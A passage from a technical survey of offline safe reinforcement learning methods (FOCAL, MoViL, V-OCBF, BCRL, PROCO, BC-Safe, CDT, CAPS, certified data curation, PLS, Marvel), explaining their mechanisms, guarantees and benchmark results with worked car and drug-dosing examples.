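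The same paper identifies a weakness in FISOR's imitation step. The weights are exponential, with a factor of 3 inside the safe region, so overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. Outside the region the factor is 5, and the same error multiplies the weight by about 148. Implementations cap the weights, but then all actions that reach the cap get the same weight.

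FOCAL, the paper's method, instead moves each recorded action a limited distance in the direction that the critic predicts will improve it. Improvement means more reward inside the region and a smaller violation outside it. During use, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those with *Q_h* above zero and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If it discards them all, it takes the one with the lowest *Q_h*. It generates less varied candidates when the state is close to the boundary.

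FOCAL kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks and at zero on ten. It took 1.43 seconds to complete 1,000 steps on a walking robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR, whose diffusion model needs many passes per action. On the nine driving tasks, however, FOCAL's reward was about the same as FISOR's and its average cost was nearly three times as high. According to the paper, the filter reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because it relies on the same learned critic.

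### Building the region one step at a time

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to the discounted update itself because it shrinks the values of distant violations towards the threshold, where small network errors can change the classification, and because a value of zero no longer marks the exact boundary. Their method, MoViL, instead starts with the set of all states that break no rule and repeatedly removes those from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. After *k* rounds, the set contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for *k* more steps. For the car, early rounds remove only states very close to the wall, and later rounds extend the removed area back to the full braking distance.

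Wang and Zhang prove that these sets shrink to the true safe region under mild technical conditions. In each round, the offline version trains a classifier on recorded steps, labelling a step 1 if it caused no violation and led to a state that survived the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The labels keep these values however far away a violation is. A state survives if at least 10% of the recorded actions there are estimated to lead to safety, or if the record shows a long enough safe continuation from it.

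To test the method, Wang and Zhang simulated a car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. They trained on 200,000 recorded steps and compared the result with a region calculated numerically from the car's equations.

| Method | Safe states marked unsafe | Unsafe states marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 5.52% | 0.00% |
| MoViL | 0.62% | 0.42% |

Wang and Zhang blame discounting for FISOR's false alarms, but an exact solution of the discounted update is never higher than the true value. Discounting alone therefore cannot make a safe state look lost, though it can make a lost state look safe. The asymmetric average is a more likely cause, because it can lead FISOR to reject a state in which most recorded actions were safe, whereas MoViL keeps a state even if only a tenth of the recorded actions were safe.

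MoViL's region is more accurate overall, but it marks more unsafe states as safe. That mistake can lead to a crash, while a false alarm only reduces the reward somewhat. A second theorem shows that the learned sets can exclude every lost state if the environment has no randomness, the errors in every round are small and there are enough rounds. In a random environment, the 10% of steps that ended safely may have done so by luck.

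During use, MoViL checks each action that a simple imitation policy proposes. If the action's safety score is below 0.99, MoViL instead chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. The replacement does not have to pass the check. MoViL stayed within the average cost limit on all 17 DSRL tasks, while FISOR exceeded it on one.

### Barrier functions and V-OCBF

A control barrier function also describes a safe region, but it limits how quickly the agent may approach the boundary. It is a smooth function *B*(*s*) that is zero or more inside the region and negative outside. The agent may take only actions that satisfy

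$$\dot B(s,a) + k\,B(s) \ge 0,$$

where *Ḃ* is the rate at which *B* changes under action *a*, and *k* is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of *B* in place of *kB*.) Far from the boundary *B* may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all.

For the braking car, *B* = *d* − *v*²/10 is the distance left over after an emergency stop. With *k* = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition gives these limits:

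| Distance to wall | *B* | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | at most +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | at most 0 |
| 12 m | 2 | at most −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | at most −5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 8 m | −2 | at most −6 m/s² (impossible) |

A filter can apply this condition to any policy. It takes the proposed action *a*_prop and solves

$$\min_{a}\ \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(s,a) + k\,B(s) \ge 0.$$

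If the policy proposes to hold its speed at 12 m, the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, but a proposal to brake at 4.5 m/s² goes through unchanged. If *B* is valid and an action that satisfies the condition always exists, a car that starts inside the region stays there. Whether *B* is valid depends on the physics. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so at 12 m it can no longer stop in time, although *B* is still positive.

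Engineers usually derive *B* by hand from known equations. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns it from recorded data. The method uses the discounted reachability update with the sign reversed, and an asymmetric average over recorded steps, with τ up to 0.99. The filter depends on how each action changes the state, so the method trains a second network to predict this. It uses this network only when the filter runs, because using it to train *B* would bring in predictions about untried actions.

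V-OCBF trains *B* directly on the observed next states, so a lucky outcome can raise its estimate just as a good action can. Suppose an action leads by chance to a state valued at either +1 or −1. With τ = 0.99, the starting state looks safe if more than 1% of the outcomes are good. FISOR is less prone to this error because it first averages over the outcomes of each action in *Q_h* and applies the asymmetric average only across actions. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances can produce overly optimistic next states, and they chose the expectile over a strict maximum partly for that reason.

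Their main test was also a car steering around an obstacle, with data from 1,500 runs of random steering. The filter corrected a policy that simply imitated the data.

| Method | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Imitation with V-OCBF filter | 98.3% |
| The same, with the car's true equations in the filter | 99.5% |
| Filter with *B* trained through the learned model | 94.6% |

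The filter reduced the policy's failures from half of its runs to about one in 58. Errors in the learned model of the car seem to cause most of the remaining failures, since using the true equations instead reduced failures to about one run in 200. In five tasks with simulated robots and speed limits, V-OCBF had the fewest violations of the methods compared.

The proof covers much less than the experiments. It shows that the filter keeps the agent in the region for one more step if *B* and its rate of change are exact, but neither network is exact. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned function is not a formally verified certificate. When no available action satisfies the condition, as for the car at 8 m, their filter permits a violation at a penalty. They report that this rarely happened.

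### A safe region for a remaining budget

Many constraints, such as the budget of 20 minutes of low blood pressure, allow some harm. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend the safe region to such constraints. They replace the worst future violation with *V_C*(*s*), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve from state *s*. *Q_C*(*s*, *a*) is the same quantity if the agent takes action *a* first. When the remaining budget is *q*, a state is safe if *V_C*(*s*) ≤ *q*, and an action is permitted if *Q_C*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *q*.

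Updating *q* by subtracting each cost as it occurs works if nothing is random, but when outcomes are random it can let the average cost exceed the budget. Suppose a patient is equally likely to respond well or badly to a first dose. At least 2 minutes of low pressure are then unavoidable if the response is good, and at least 22 if it is bad. The expected minimum is 12, so the dose is within the budget of 20. But if the policy then uses the full 20 minutes on patients who respond well, the average is at least 21, because the other patients have at least 22.

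Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update:

$$q' = V_C(s') + \frac{q - Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Ignoring the discount, the dose leaves a margin of 20 − 12 = 8 minutes. The update adds this margin to the new minimum, giving a budget of 10 minutes to patients who respond well and 30 to the others, for an average of 20. Any policy restricted to permitted actions provably has an expected cost within the original budget, provided the budget is achievable and the cost values are exact. The guarantee still covers only the average, and the agent can allow a patient who is doing badly more low pressure than the nominal limit.

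To apply this offline, the method (BCRL) first learns *V_C* and *Q_C* from the recorded data, ignoring reward. It then gives each recorded step a random budget large enough to cover the action taken, and trains a policy that takes both the state and the budget as input, so one policy can serve many budgets. However, nothing blocks an action that exceeds the budget during use. The method relies on the policy having imitated only actions within budget, and on a cost critic that may be wrong.

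BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. Each result is an average over three different limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest one and still count as safe. The results also varied widely. On one navigation task, the cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In simulated tests on the most congested fifth of the scenarios, the ship it controlled came within 555 m of another vessel in 26% of runs, compared with 30% for the human captains. It reached its destination in 88% of runs. One competing method reduced close encounters to 11% but never reached the destination. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and could not react, so the test does not show what would happen if a real captain responded to the policy.

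### When the record contains no violations

All of these methods use recorded violations to learn where danger begins. If the record has none, every label in FISOR's update is −1, so a value of −1 everywhere fits the data perfectly and the whole state space looks safe. The record may even include lost states labelled "safe". For example, if a supervisor stops the car whenever it is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the recording ends there, the last state is labelled "safe" even though a crash is unavoidable from it.

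PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, supplies the missing violations from written knowledge and simulation:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the constraint, and writes a cost function in code. Its instructions ask for a function stricter than the constraint, which for the car might mean marking any position within 1 m of the wall as unsafe.
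2. The developer checks the function on up to 100 unsafe examples, if any exist, and requires it to flag them all. It must also flag a share of the safe data within a chosen range. If it fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
3. Several networks learn from the record how actions change the state. PROCO simulates short runs from recorded states, with some noise in the actions, and keeps every run that includes at least one state the cost function marks as unsafe.
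4. It trains the reachability value on the recorded and simulated steps. For simulated steps, it uses the most dangerous prediction among the networks.

The strict cost function helps because the simulation reaches a state marked unsafe in fewer steps, so prediction errors have less time to build up.

The paper proves that PROCO identifies every lost state if a violation always follows such a state within a fixed number of steps and the networks' predictions always include the true outcome. Real models rarely meet the second condition, as the paper acknowledges. A further theorem allows for model error, but its guarantee weakens as the error and the number of simulated steps grow.

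The paper reports that adding PROCO to existing offline algorithms improved safety performance by over 400% on data without violations, in tests on a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety-Gymnasium. An operator would need to know how many violations remained, which this relative figure does not show.

PROCO also depends on things that the other methods do not use. The written description must mention every relevant danger, and the language model must translate it correctly into code. If the description of a hospital task omits a drug interaction, simulation will not reveal it. The predictions must also be accurate near the boundary, where a record without violations has the least data. For example, data from a car that has never braked hard gives the networks little evidence of how well its brakes work.

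The check on unsafe examples offers limited protection. Even if 100 examples were a random sample of all unsafe states and the function flagged every one, it could still miss up to about 3% of unsafe states (at 95% confidence). The true figure may be higher if the language model revised its code after failing on the same examples, because they are then no longer an independent test. If no function passes within the allowed number of attempts, PROCO uses the best one so far. If there are no unsafe examples, the boundary depends only on the description and the language model.

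## Imitating the safe part of the data

The methods described so far try to learn what makes an action dangerous. A simpler approach is to find the recorded runs that went well and train a policy to imitate them. The policy has to extrapolate little because it copies recorded actions, but someone must decide which runs to copy.

### Copying only the runs within budget

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. It ignores rewards and costs, so a clone of the whole record also copies the behaviour policy's violations. BC-Safe, a standard baseline for the DSRL benchmark, discards every run whose total cost exceeded the budget and clones the rest. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming compared BC-Safe with cloning the whole record on 15 DSRL tasks. Cloning the whole record kept the average cost within budget on two tasks, and BC-Safe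 did so on 12.

BC-Safe needs every run labelled, but only as "within budget" or "over budget". Changing the budget requires selecting the runs and training again. It also discards most of the data on many tasks, where as few as 9% of the runs are safe. On a simulated drone, reward fell from 383 with all the data to 160 with only the safe runs.

A policy trained only on safe runs can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, BC-Safe's average cost was 37 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute the large violations to imitation errors and the smaller ones to BC-Safe accepting runs that are barely within budget.

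When outcomes are random, a run can also stay within the budget by luck. Suppose doctors give every patient the same dose, which causes 50 minutes of low blood pressure in 60% of patients and none in the rest. The average is 30 minutes, and the budget is 20. BC-Safe would keep only the runs with no low blood pressure, but a policy that copied them would give the same dose and still cause an average of 30 minutes.

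### Setting a target cost: CDT

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method, CDT, that can learn from unsafe runs too. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict actions from a sequence of earlier steps. As *CORMA* (2026) describes the method, each recorded step also carries the reward and cost that remained in its run:

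$$R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{H} r_j, \qquad C_t = \sum_{j=t}^{H} c_j.$$

The network learns to predict the recorded action from these totals and the last few states and actions. The totals are unknown during use, so the operator supplies a target reward *R*₁ and a target cost *C*₁ instead. After each step, CDT subtracts the actual reward and cost from the targets. With a cost target of 20, for example, 3 minutes of low pressure reduce the remaining target to 17. The same trained network can be used with many different cost targets.

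The targets are only inputs, however, and nothing forces the achieved cost to match them. Haroon and Fleming trained CDT on all the data for each task and ran it with several cost targets:

| Task | Budget | Cost with target 5 | Cost with target 10 | Cost with target equal to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot with a speed limit) | 20 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 21.5 |
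| CarGoal1 (car that must reach a goal and avoid hazards) | 25 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| PointButton1 (robot that must press buttons and avoid hazards) | 25 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 101.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the cost was far below a target of 20. On CarGoal1, it was well above every target, and lowering the target did not reduce it. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to the data, which do not contain the combination of reward and cost requested from CDT. The CarGoal1 data do include low-cost runs, since BC-Safe achieved a cost of about 9 using them, but BC-Safe's reward was about 10, compared with about 25 for CDT. If few recorded runs combine a high reward with a low cost, the network has to extrapolate when the operator asks for both.

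CDT can also imitate risky actions that turned out harmless by luck. In the dosing example, the same dose precedes both harmless and harmful runs, so CDT still chooses that dose when its cost target is zero. Once a run exceeds its cost target, the remaining target becomes negative, a value that never appears in the training data because costs are not negative.

CDT kept the average cost within budget on five of the 15 tasks when the target was set to the budget, and on seven when the best target was used for each task. Finding the best target requires trial runs, though. These are a form of adjustment after release, which the next section covers.

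### Switching policies when the budget changes: CAPS

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle changing budgets with a method called CAPS. The main version trains two policies, one to maximise reward and one to minimise cost. At each step, both propose an action. CAPS keeps the proposals that satisfy

$$\text{cost so far} + Q_c(s,a) \le b,$$

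where *Q_c* predicts the future cost of taking action *a* and then following the cost-minimising policy. It takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

Suppose a patient has already had 8 minutes of low pressure and the budget is 20 minutes. The reward policy would give a high dose, with a predicted 15 more minutes of low pressure, and the cost policy would give a low dose, with a predicted 4 more. CAPS gives the low dose because 8 + 15 exceeds 20. If the operator raises the budget to 25, CAPS gives the high dose without retraining.

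The paper proves a limit on expected cost if *Q_c* is exact and the lowest achievable cost is within budget:

$$J_c(\pi) \le b + H\varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the largest difference in unavoidable future cost between the possible next states after any one action. If nothing is random, ε is zero and the budget holds. In the previous section's first-dose example, the unavoidable cost was 2 minutes after a good response and 22 after a bad one. That makes ε at least 20, so the bound for a 100-minute stay is at least 2,020 minutes, which is useless.

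In tests, CAPS kept its average cost within the limit on 34 of 38 DSRL tasks, and CDT did so on 19. Both did worse with tighter limits. At the strictest setting (a limit of 5 or 10, depending on the benchmark), CAPS succeeded on 18 tasks and CDT on 11, compared with 33 and 25 at the loosest (40 or 80).

Chemingui and colleagues also tried replacing *Q_c* with estimates from fitted Q evaluation. These often put both actions over the limit, so CAPS kept falling back to the one with the lower estimate and earned little reward. The researchers attribute this to estimation error. But evaluating the reward policy gives estimates for an agent that follows that policy for the rest of the run, whereas *Q_c* is for an agent that switches to the safest policy. Even perfect estimates would therefore rule out more actions than *Q_c* does.

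### Scoring runs from comparisons of clips

CDT and CAPS need a numerical cost for every step. In some tasks nobody can write down a reliable cost function, but a person can still say which of two short clips looks safer. Haroon and Fleming use such comparisons to choose runs for imitation, in a method they call certified safety curation. It trains a network to give each state *s* a safety value *V*(*s*), using the rule

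$$\Pr[A \text{ is safer than } B] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}},$$

where *V_A* and *V_B* are the sums of the values over the states in clips *A* and *B*. If *V_A* is larger by 2, the predicted probability is 88%. For each task, the researchers trained on 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. A run's score is the average value of its states, and the policy imitates all runs that score above a threshold. In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function made the comparisons, so the results do not show how well the method works with human judges.

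Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, instead use a small set of runs that someone has marked as bad. They train a cost model to give these runs higher total costs than ordinary runs, then clone all the ordinary runs with a penalty on predicted cost. This keeps more data, but the cost model outputs a likelihood of bad behaviour between 0 and 1, which an operator cannot compare with a budget of 20 minutes.

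### Why reweighting single steps fails

A safety value could also be used to weight each recorded step during cloning, so that no run has to be discarded. Haroon and Fleming tested this using the exact cost of each step instead of the learned value. The average cost was 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, a four-legged robot, against a budget of 20 for each. Cloning all the data without weights gave 106 and 175. Weighting by the exact discounted future cost did not help either, giving 297 and 251.

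Their explanation is that safe behaviour often takes many coordinated steps, and reweighting breaks up these sequences. They prove this for a simple corridor with a safe and a risky action at each step and a budget of zero. The state is only the step number, so the policy cannot remember how a run began. Suppose 20% of the runs come from an expert who is always safe. In the other runs, each action is safe with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. At each step, 76% of the recorded actions are therefore safe.

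Weighting safe actions 20 times as heavily as risky ones raises the clone's chance of a safe action to

$$\frac{0.76 \times 20}{0.76 \times 20 + 0.24} \approx 0.984.$$

The clone then has a 73% chance of making no mistake over 20 steps, and about a one in six million chance over 1,000 steps. Raising the 1,000-step chance to 90% would require a weight of about 3,000. A clone that copies only the runs with zero cost is always safe, however long the corridor.

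The corridor example is slightly too simple, because discarding every risky step would also work there. In a real task, the harmful action may come well before the cost, as when a car fails to brake in time. Discarding only the steps where the cost occurs would then leave the mistake in the data.

Reweighting met the budget in some experiments. When the researchers also estimated each possible action's effect, using full cost labels and a learned model of the environment, reweighting came within budget on HalfCheetah and Ant, with costs of 0 and 5, but remained over budget on three of the four navigation tasks tested. With the learned value, it met the budget on seven of nine tasks, but on HalfCheetah it earned a reward of only 544, compared with 2,124 for selecting whole runs.

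### Testing the threshold on 200 labelled runs

A score learned from comparisons has no natural threshold for "safe enough". Haroon and Fleming choose one with the method in *Learn then Test* (2021), which uses separate labelled data to select a setting for a trained model. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the method's guarantee holds whatever the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. Here the setting is the score threshold, and the risk to control is the share of selected runs that exceed the budget.

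The procedure draws 200 runs at random from the dataset, and a judge labels each as within or over budget. It then tests a list of 12 thresholds, fixed in advance, from the strictest (the top 15% of runs) to the loosest (the top 70%). At each threshold, let *N* be the number of selected runs, *m* the number of these that have labels, and *k* the number of labelled ones that are unsafe. The test calculates how likely it would be to see *k* or fewer unsafe runs if the selection only just broke the limit α:

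$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{U}{i}\binom{N-U}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}, \qquad U = \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor + 1.$$

This is a sum of hypergeometric probabilities, which describe samples drawn without replacement from a finite set. If *p* is at most δ, the threshold passes and the procedure tests the next one. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last threshold that passed.

In a dataset of 1,000 runs, the strictest threshold selects 150. With α = 0.25, the selection may contain at most 37 unsafe runs, so *U* is 38. If 28 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the selection and 3 of them are unsafe, *p* is about 0.036, and the threshold passes at δ = 0.1. If 4 are unsafe, *p* is about 0.102, and it narrowly fails. To pass, the sample can therefore be at most 11% unsafe (3 in 28), well below the 25% limit. If 15 of the 150 selected runs were unsafe (10%), a sample of this size would pass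 about 70% of the time.

Unlike the repeated policy tests described earlier, this procedure doesn't need a stricter level for each test. Suppose the first three selections on the list meet the limit and the fourth does not. The procedure can certify the fourth or a later one only if the fourth passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. In trials that repeatedly sampled labels, the procedure certified one navigation task 65% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers divided δ among the thresholds.

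If the strictest threshold fails, the procedure certifies nothing. It still returns a selection for cloning, marked as uncertified, whose size depends on a cautious estimate of how many runs in the dataset are safe. More labels help only if the score can isolate a safe enough group of runs. On the navigation task PointGoal1, about 140 labels gave a 50% chance of a certificate, while the harder CarGoal2 needed about 1,064. If every selection breaks the limit, the chance of a certificate stays at or below δ, however many labels the operator collects.

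### What the certificate guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure does not certify a selection whose unsafe fraction exceeds α:

$$\Pr\big[\text{a selection is certified and its unsafe fraction exceeds } \alpha\big] \le \delta.$$

The probability is over the random choice of runs to label. The guarantee requires correct labels but makes no assumption about the score, so noisy comparisons of clips can cause more refusals but don't invalidate the guarantee.

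It does not say that a given certificate has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. Haroon and Fleming drew 2,000 new sets of 200 labelled runs for each trained score and compared the certificates with the true labels:

| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a wrong certificate | Share of certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
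| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The guarantee holds on every task, since the third column stays below 10%. But on PointGoal2 and Ant, every certificate was wrong. The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most δ divided by the probability of getting one. This bound is 15% for PointGoal1 and 42% for HalfCheetah. An operator can estimate it from the same 200 labels, but the estimate was too low on some tasks where certificates were rare.

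The certificate also covers only the training set. With α = 0.25, 75% of the selected runs could have no low pressure while the other 25% have 400 minutes each. The average would be 100 minutes per run, so even a policy that reproduced the selection perfectly would use five times the 20-minute budget.

The paper also bounds the cost that imitation errors can add. The expected cost of a policy cloned from a selection of the data exceeds the selection's by at most 2*H*²*c*_maxε, where *H* is the number of steps, *c*_max is the largest cost of a step and ε is the average imitation error. For 1,000 steps with costs of at most 1 and an error of 0.001, the bound is 2,000, which is uninformative because the total cost cannot exceed 1,000.

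Only 14.5% of the selected runs for Swimmer were unsafe, but the policies cloned from them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The paper describes this selection as certified, but the procedure did not certify Swimmer and returned its uncertified selection. The example still shows that a training set can meet the 25% limit and produce an unsafe policy.

### Measured results

With α = 0.25, δ = 0.1 and 200 labels, the policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, as many as BC-Safe. The procedure certified only the selections for HalfCheetah, Walker2d (a two-legged walker), CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The policies met the budget on all four of these tasks and on eight of the other 11, but the guarantee does not cover those eight successes.

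Haroon and Fleming attribute part of this difference to the strict labels, which count a run with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25. Some uncertified selections had more than 25% unsafe runs but still produced policies within budget. BC-Safe also exceeded the budget on all three failed tasks.

The comparisons of clips contributed less than one might expect. A classifier trained only on the 200 labelled runs selected data that kept 11 tasks within budget, while selecting runs at random succeeded on only one. But the operator could not also use those labels to test the selection, because the classifier had been trained on them.

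An operator can also train a different learner on a certified selection. On CarGoal1, CDT exceeded the budget when trained on all the data. Retraining it on the certified selection lowered its cost from 36.9 to 6.8, but also lowered its reward from 26 to 7.5. Across three different selections for each of the four certified tasks, all 36 retrained CDT policies stayed within budget.

That changed when the researchers raised α to 0.40. CDT met the budget on only 14 of 24 selections, compared with 22 for plain cloning. CDT aims for high reward, so it tends to imitate the high-reward runs in a selection, which are often unsafe. A clone imitates the average run, so a minority of unsafe runs affects it less. The right value of α therefore depends on which learner will use the data.

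Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 new episodes to obtain a guarantee about the policies themselves. A confidence bound on expected cost was within budget for every trained policy on ten of the 15 tasks. In a separate set of 100 episodes per policy, pooled across tasks, the 90% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that went over budget was 22%, compared with 63% for cloning all the data. These tests require running the policies, which may be too dangerous outside a simulator.

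## Adjusting a policy safely after release

Recorded data can fail to show whether a policy is safe, however many runs they contain. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, more records would only have confirmed the 3.8% harm rate for the high dose, though that dose would harm 11% of patients if everyone received it.

Running the new policy avoids this problem because each run shows its effects directly. Among 100 supervised patients on the high dose, about 11 would come to harm instead of the expected 4, which is good evidence that the records were misleading. But the trial would have harmed those patients, so an operator needs to choose trial runs that are likely to stay within budget. One approach is to start from a cautious policy and change it in small steps.

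### Adjusting two numbers: PLS

Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), a method by Wachi and colleagues, adjusts a policy safely after release. It trains a CDT, the network that takes a target reward *R* and a target cost *G* as inputs, offline. After release, the network stays fixed and only the two targets change. The actual cost can be far from the target cost, as the previous section showed, so PLS measures how the actual and target costs are related.

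Each measurement runs the policy for 20 episodes with one pair of targets, *z* = (*R*, *G*), and averages the results. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then predicts the cost of every other pair. Each prediction has a mean μ(*z*) and a standard deviation σ(*z*), which is small near measured pairs and large far from them. In round *j*, the upper bound on the average cost is

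$$u_j(z) = \mu(z) + \alpha_j\,\sigma(z), \qquad \alpha_j = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|\mathcal{Z}|\,j^2\,\pi^2}{6\Delta}},$$

where |𝒵| is the number of candidate pairs, Δ is the permitted chance of error and π is the number 3.14. With 1,000 pairs and Δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean in the first round and 5.5 in the tenth. These wide margins make the bounds hold for all pairs and all rounds simultaneously. PLS can therefore use the results of one trial to choose the next, which would have invalidated the safety tests described earlier.

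PLS also assumes that the cost changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two pairs. This number is called the Lipschitz constant. If *z* is already on the list of safe pairs, PLS adds another pair *z′* when

$$u(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b,$$

where *d* is the distance between them. With an upper bound of 12, a budget of 20 and *L* = 2, the condition is 12 + 2*d* ≤ 20, so PLS admits pairs up to a distance of 4. If a measurement at that distance then gives an upper bound of 17, PLS can go another 1.5 units. The steps get shorter as the cost approaches the budget. If the true constant were 3, a pair at distance 4 could cost as much as 24, and the first trial there could exceed the budget.

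PLS first measures the pairs with the most uncertain costs, if the result might add new pairs to the list. Once the uncertainty is small enough, it searches the list for the highest reward, then keeps the best pair for long-term use. Because PLS adjusts only two numbers, it needs far fewer runs than training a network does. Ten measurements, for example, take 200 runs.

The rule for adding pairs comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for tuning a system through real experiments. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt requires a known Lipschitz constant and some inputs known to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints at once and uses it to tune robots.

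The Lipschitz constant is hard to set. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes it as safety-critical but typically unknown, and notes that a worst-case value is usually too large for the safe set to grow. In the example above, *L* = 16 would limit the first step to half a unit.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget, however many trials it runs.

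The theorem requires a starting pair known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because an operator can choose low targets. But in Haroon and Fleming's tests on CarGoal1, CDT far exceeded the budget even with a low target cost. A lower target reward might have helped, but nobody could have known that from the targets alone. In the PLS experiments, the starting pairs had target costs of 0 to 5 and target rewards from a range chosen for each task. A hospital would have to test its starting pair on real patients, and the test in the earlier example with Hoeffding's inequality took 306 runs.

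The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process describes the cost correctly. To justify using one, Wachi and colleagues prove that the gap between target and actual results behaves like *H*²/√*n* times a Gaussian process, plus a small bias, where *H* is the number of steps in each run and *n* is the number of recorded runs. This result requires an environment with almost no randomness, which rules out most medical tasks. The result also doesn't ensure that the gap is small. With runs of 100 steps and 10,000 recorded runs, *H*²/√*n* is 100, as large as the highest possible cost.

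The experiments set the Lipschitz constant *L* to 0, which departs from the theorem. Taken literally, the rule would then admit every pair as soon as one was within budget. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) also uses no Lipschitz constant, but it admits a setting only if the Gaussian process's bound for that setting is safe. PLS presumably did the same. Safety then depends entirely on how quickly the developer allows costs to vary in the Gaussian process.

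Another assumption is that measurement noise is normally distributed, which is doubtful when harm is rare but severe. Suppose a pair of targets causes 400 minutes of low blood pressure in 10% of stays and none in the rest. The average is 40 minutes, twice the budget, but 20 trial runs have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of showing no harm. The Gaussian process would then treat the pair's measured average as 0 minutes.

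PLS keeps the lowest upper bound it has found for each pair, so the safe set cannot shrink. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses the same method. This is harmless if every bound is correct, but a pair with a wrong bound stays in the safe set even after bad results, so an operator would want a separate rule for removing it.

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few deployments may be unsafe, because the guarantee is probabilistic and it is not always feasible to fit an accurate Gaussian process. In their experiments, PLS stayed within the limit in most trials and recovered quickly after the unsafe ones, and its final policies met the limit on all nine simulated tasks. Each trial involves 20 runs, so a single unsafe trial in a medical setting could affect 20 patients.

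### Fine-tuning the whole policy

PLS can only choose among behaviours the network has already learned. Fine-tuning trains the network further on new runs, so it can find better behaviour, but it changes too many parameters for anyone to map their effect on cost.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, first tried simply giving an offline policy and its critics to a standard online Lagrangian algorithm. The results varied widely. On a task where a ball moves in circles, the policy became so cautious that its reward fell from 166 to 55, with a cost of zero. On HalfCheetah, the cost rose from 17 to 180.5, well above the limit of 20.

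Chen and colleagues identify two causes. First, offline critics such as CPQ's are designed to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, which discourages the agent from trying them and learning their real cost. Second, the multiplier on cost learned offline does not suit online training. On the ball task, one offline algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, whereas online training needed about 0.65.

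The Marvel method corrects the critics before any new runs by applying a form of fitted Q evaluation to the recorded data, omitting the penalty on unfamiliar actions. On the ball task, this raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual costs from 0.17 to 0.83 for recorded states and actions, and from −0.25 to only 0.36 for randomly chosen states and actions.

During fine-tuning, Marvel sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

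$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_p\,e + I + K_d\,D\big).$$

Here *e* is the recent excess over the cost limit, *I* accumulates past excesses, *D* measures how fast the cost is rising, and *K_p* and *K_d* are adjustable weights. The multiplier therefore responds to a sudden rise in cost more quickly than the plain Lagrangian rule, which only accumulates past excesses.

Chen and colleagues compared Marvel with direct fine-tuning and with three methods adapted from unconstrained learning (SO2, PEX and JSRL). All five methods used the same PID controller. The following table shows in how many of eight combinations of task and offline algorithm each method exceeded the cost limit. Before fine-tuning, the offline policies exceeded it in two of the eight.

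| Method | Over the limit after a fifth of training | Over the limit at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Marvel | 1 | 0 |
| SO2 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 6 | 4 |
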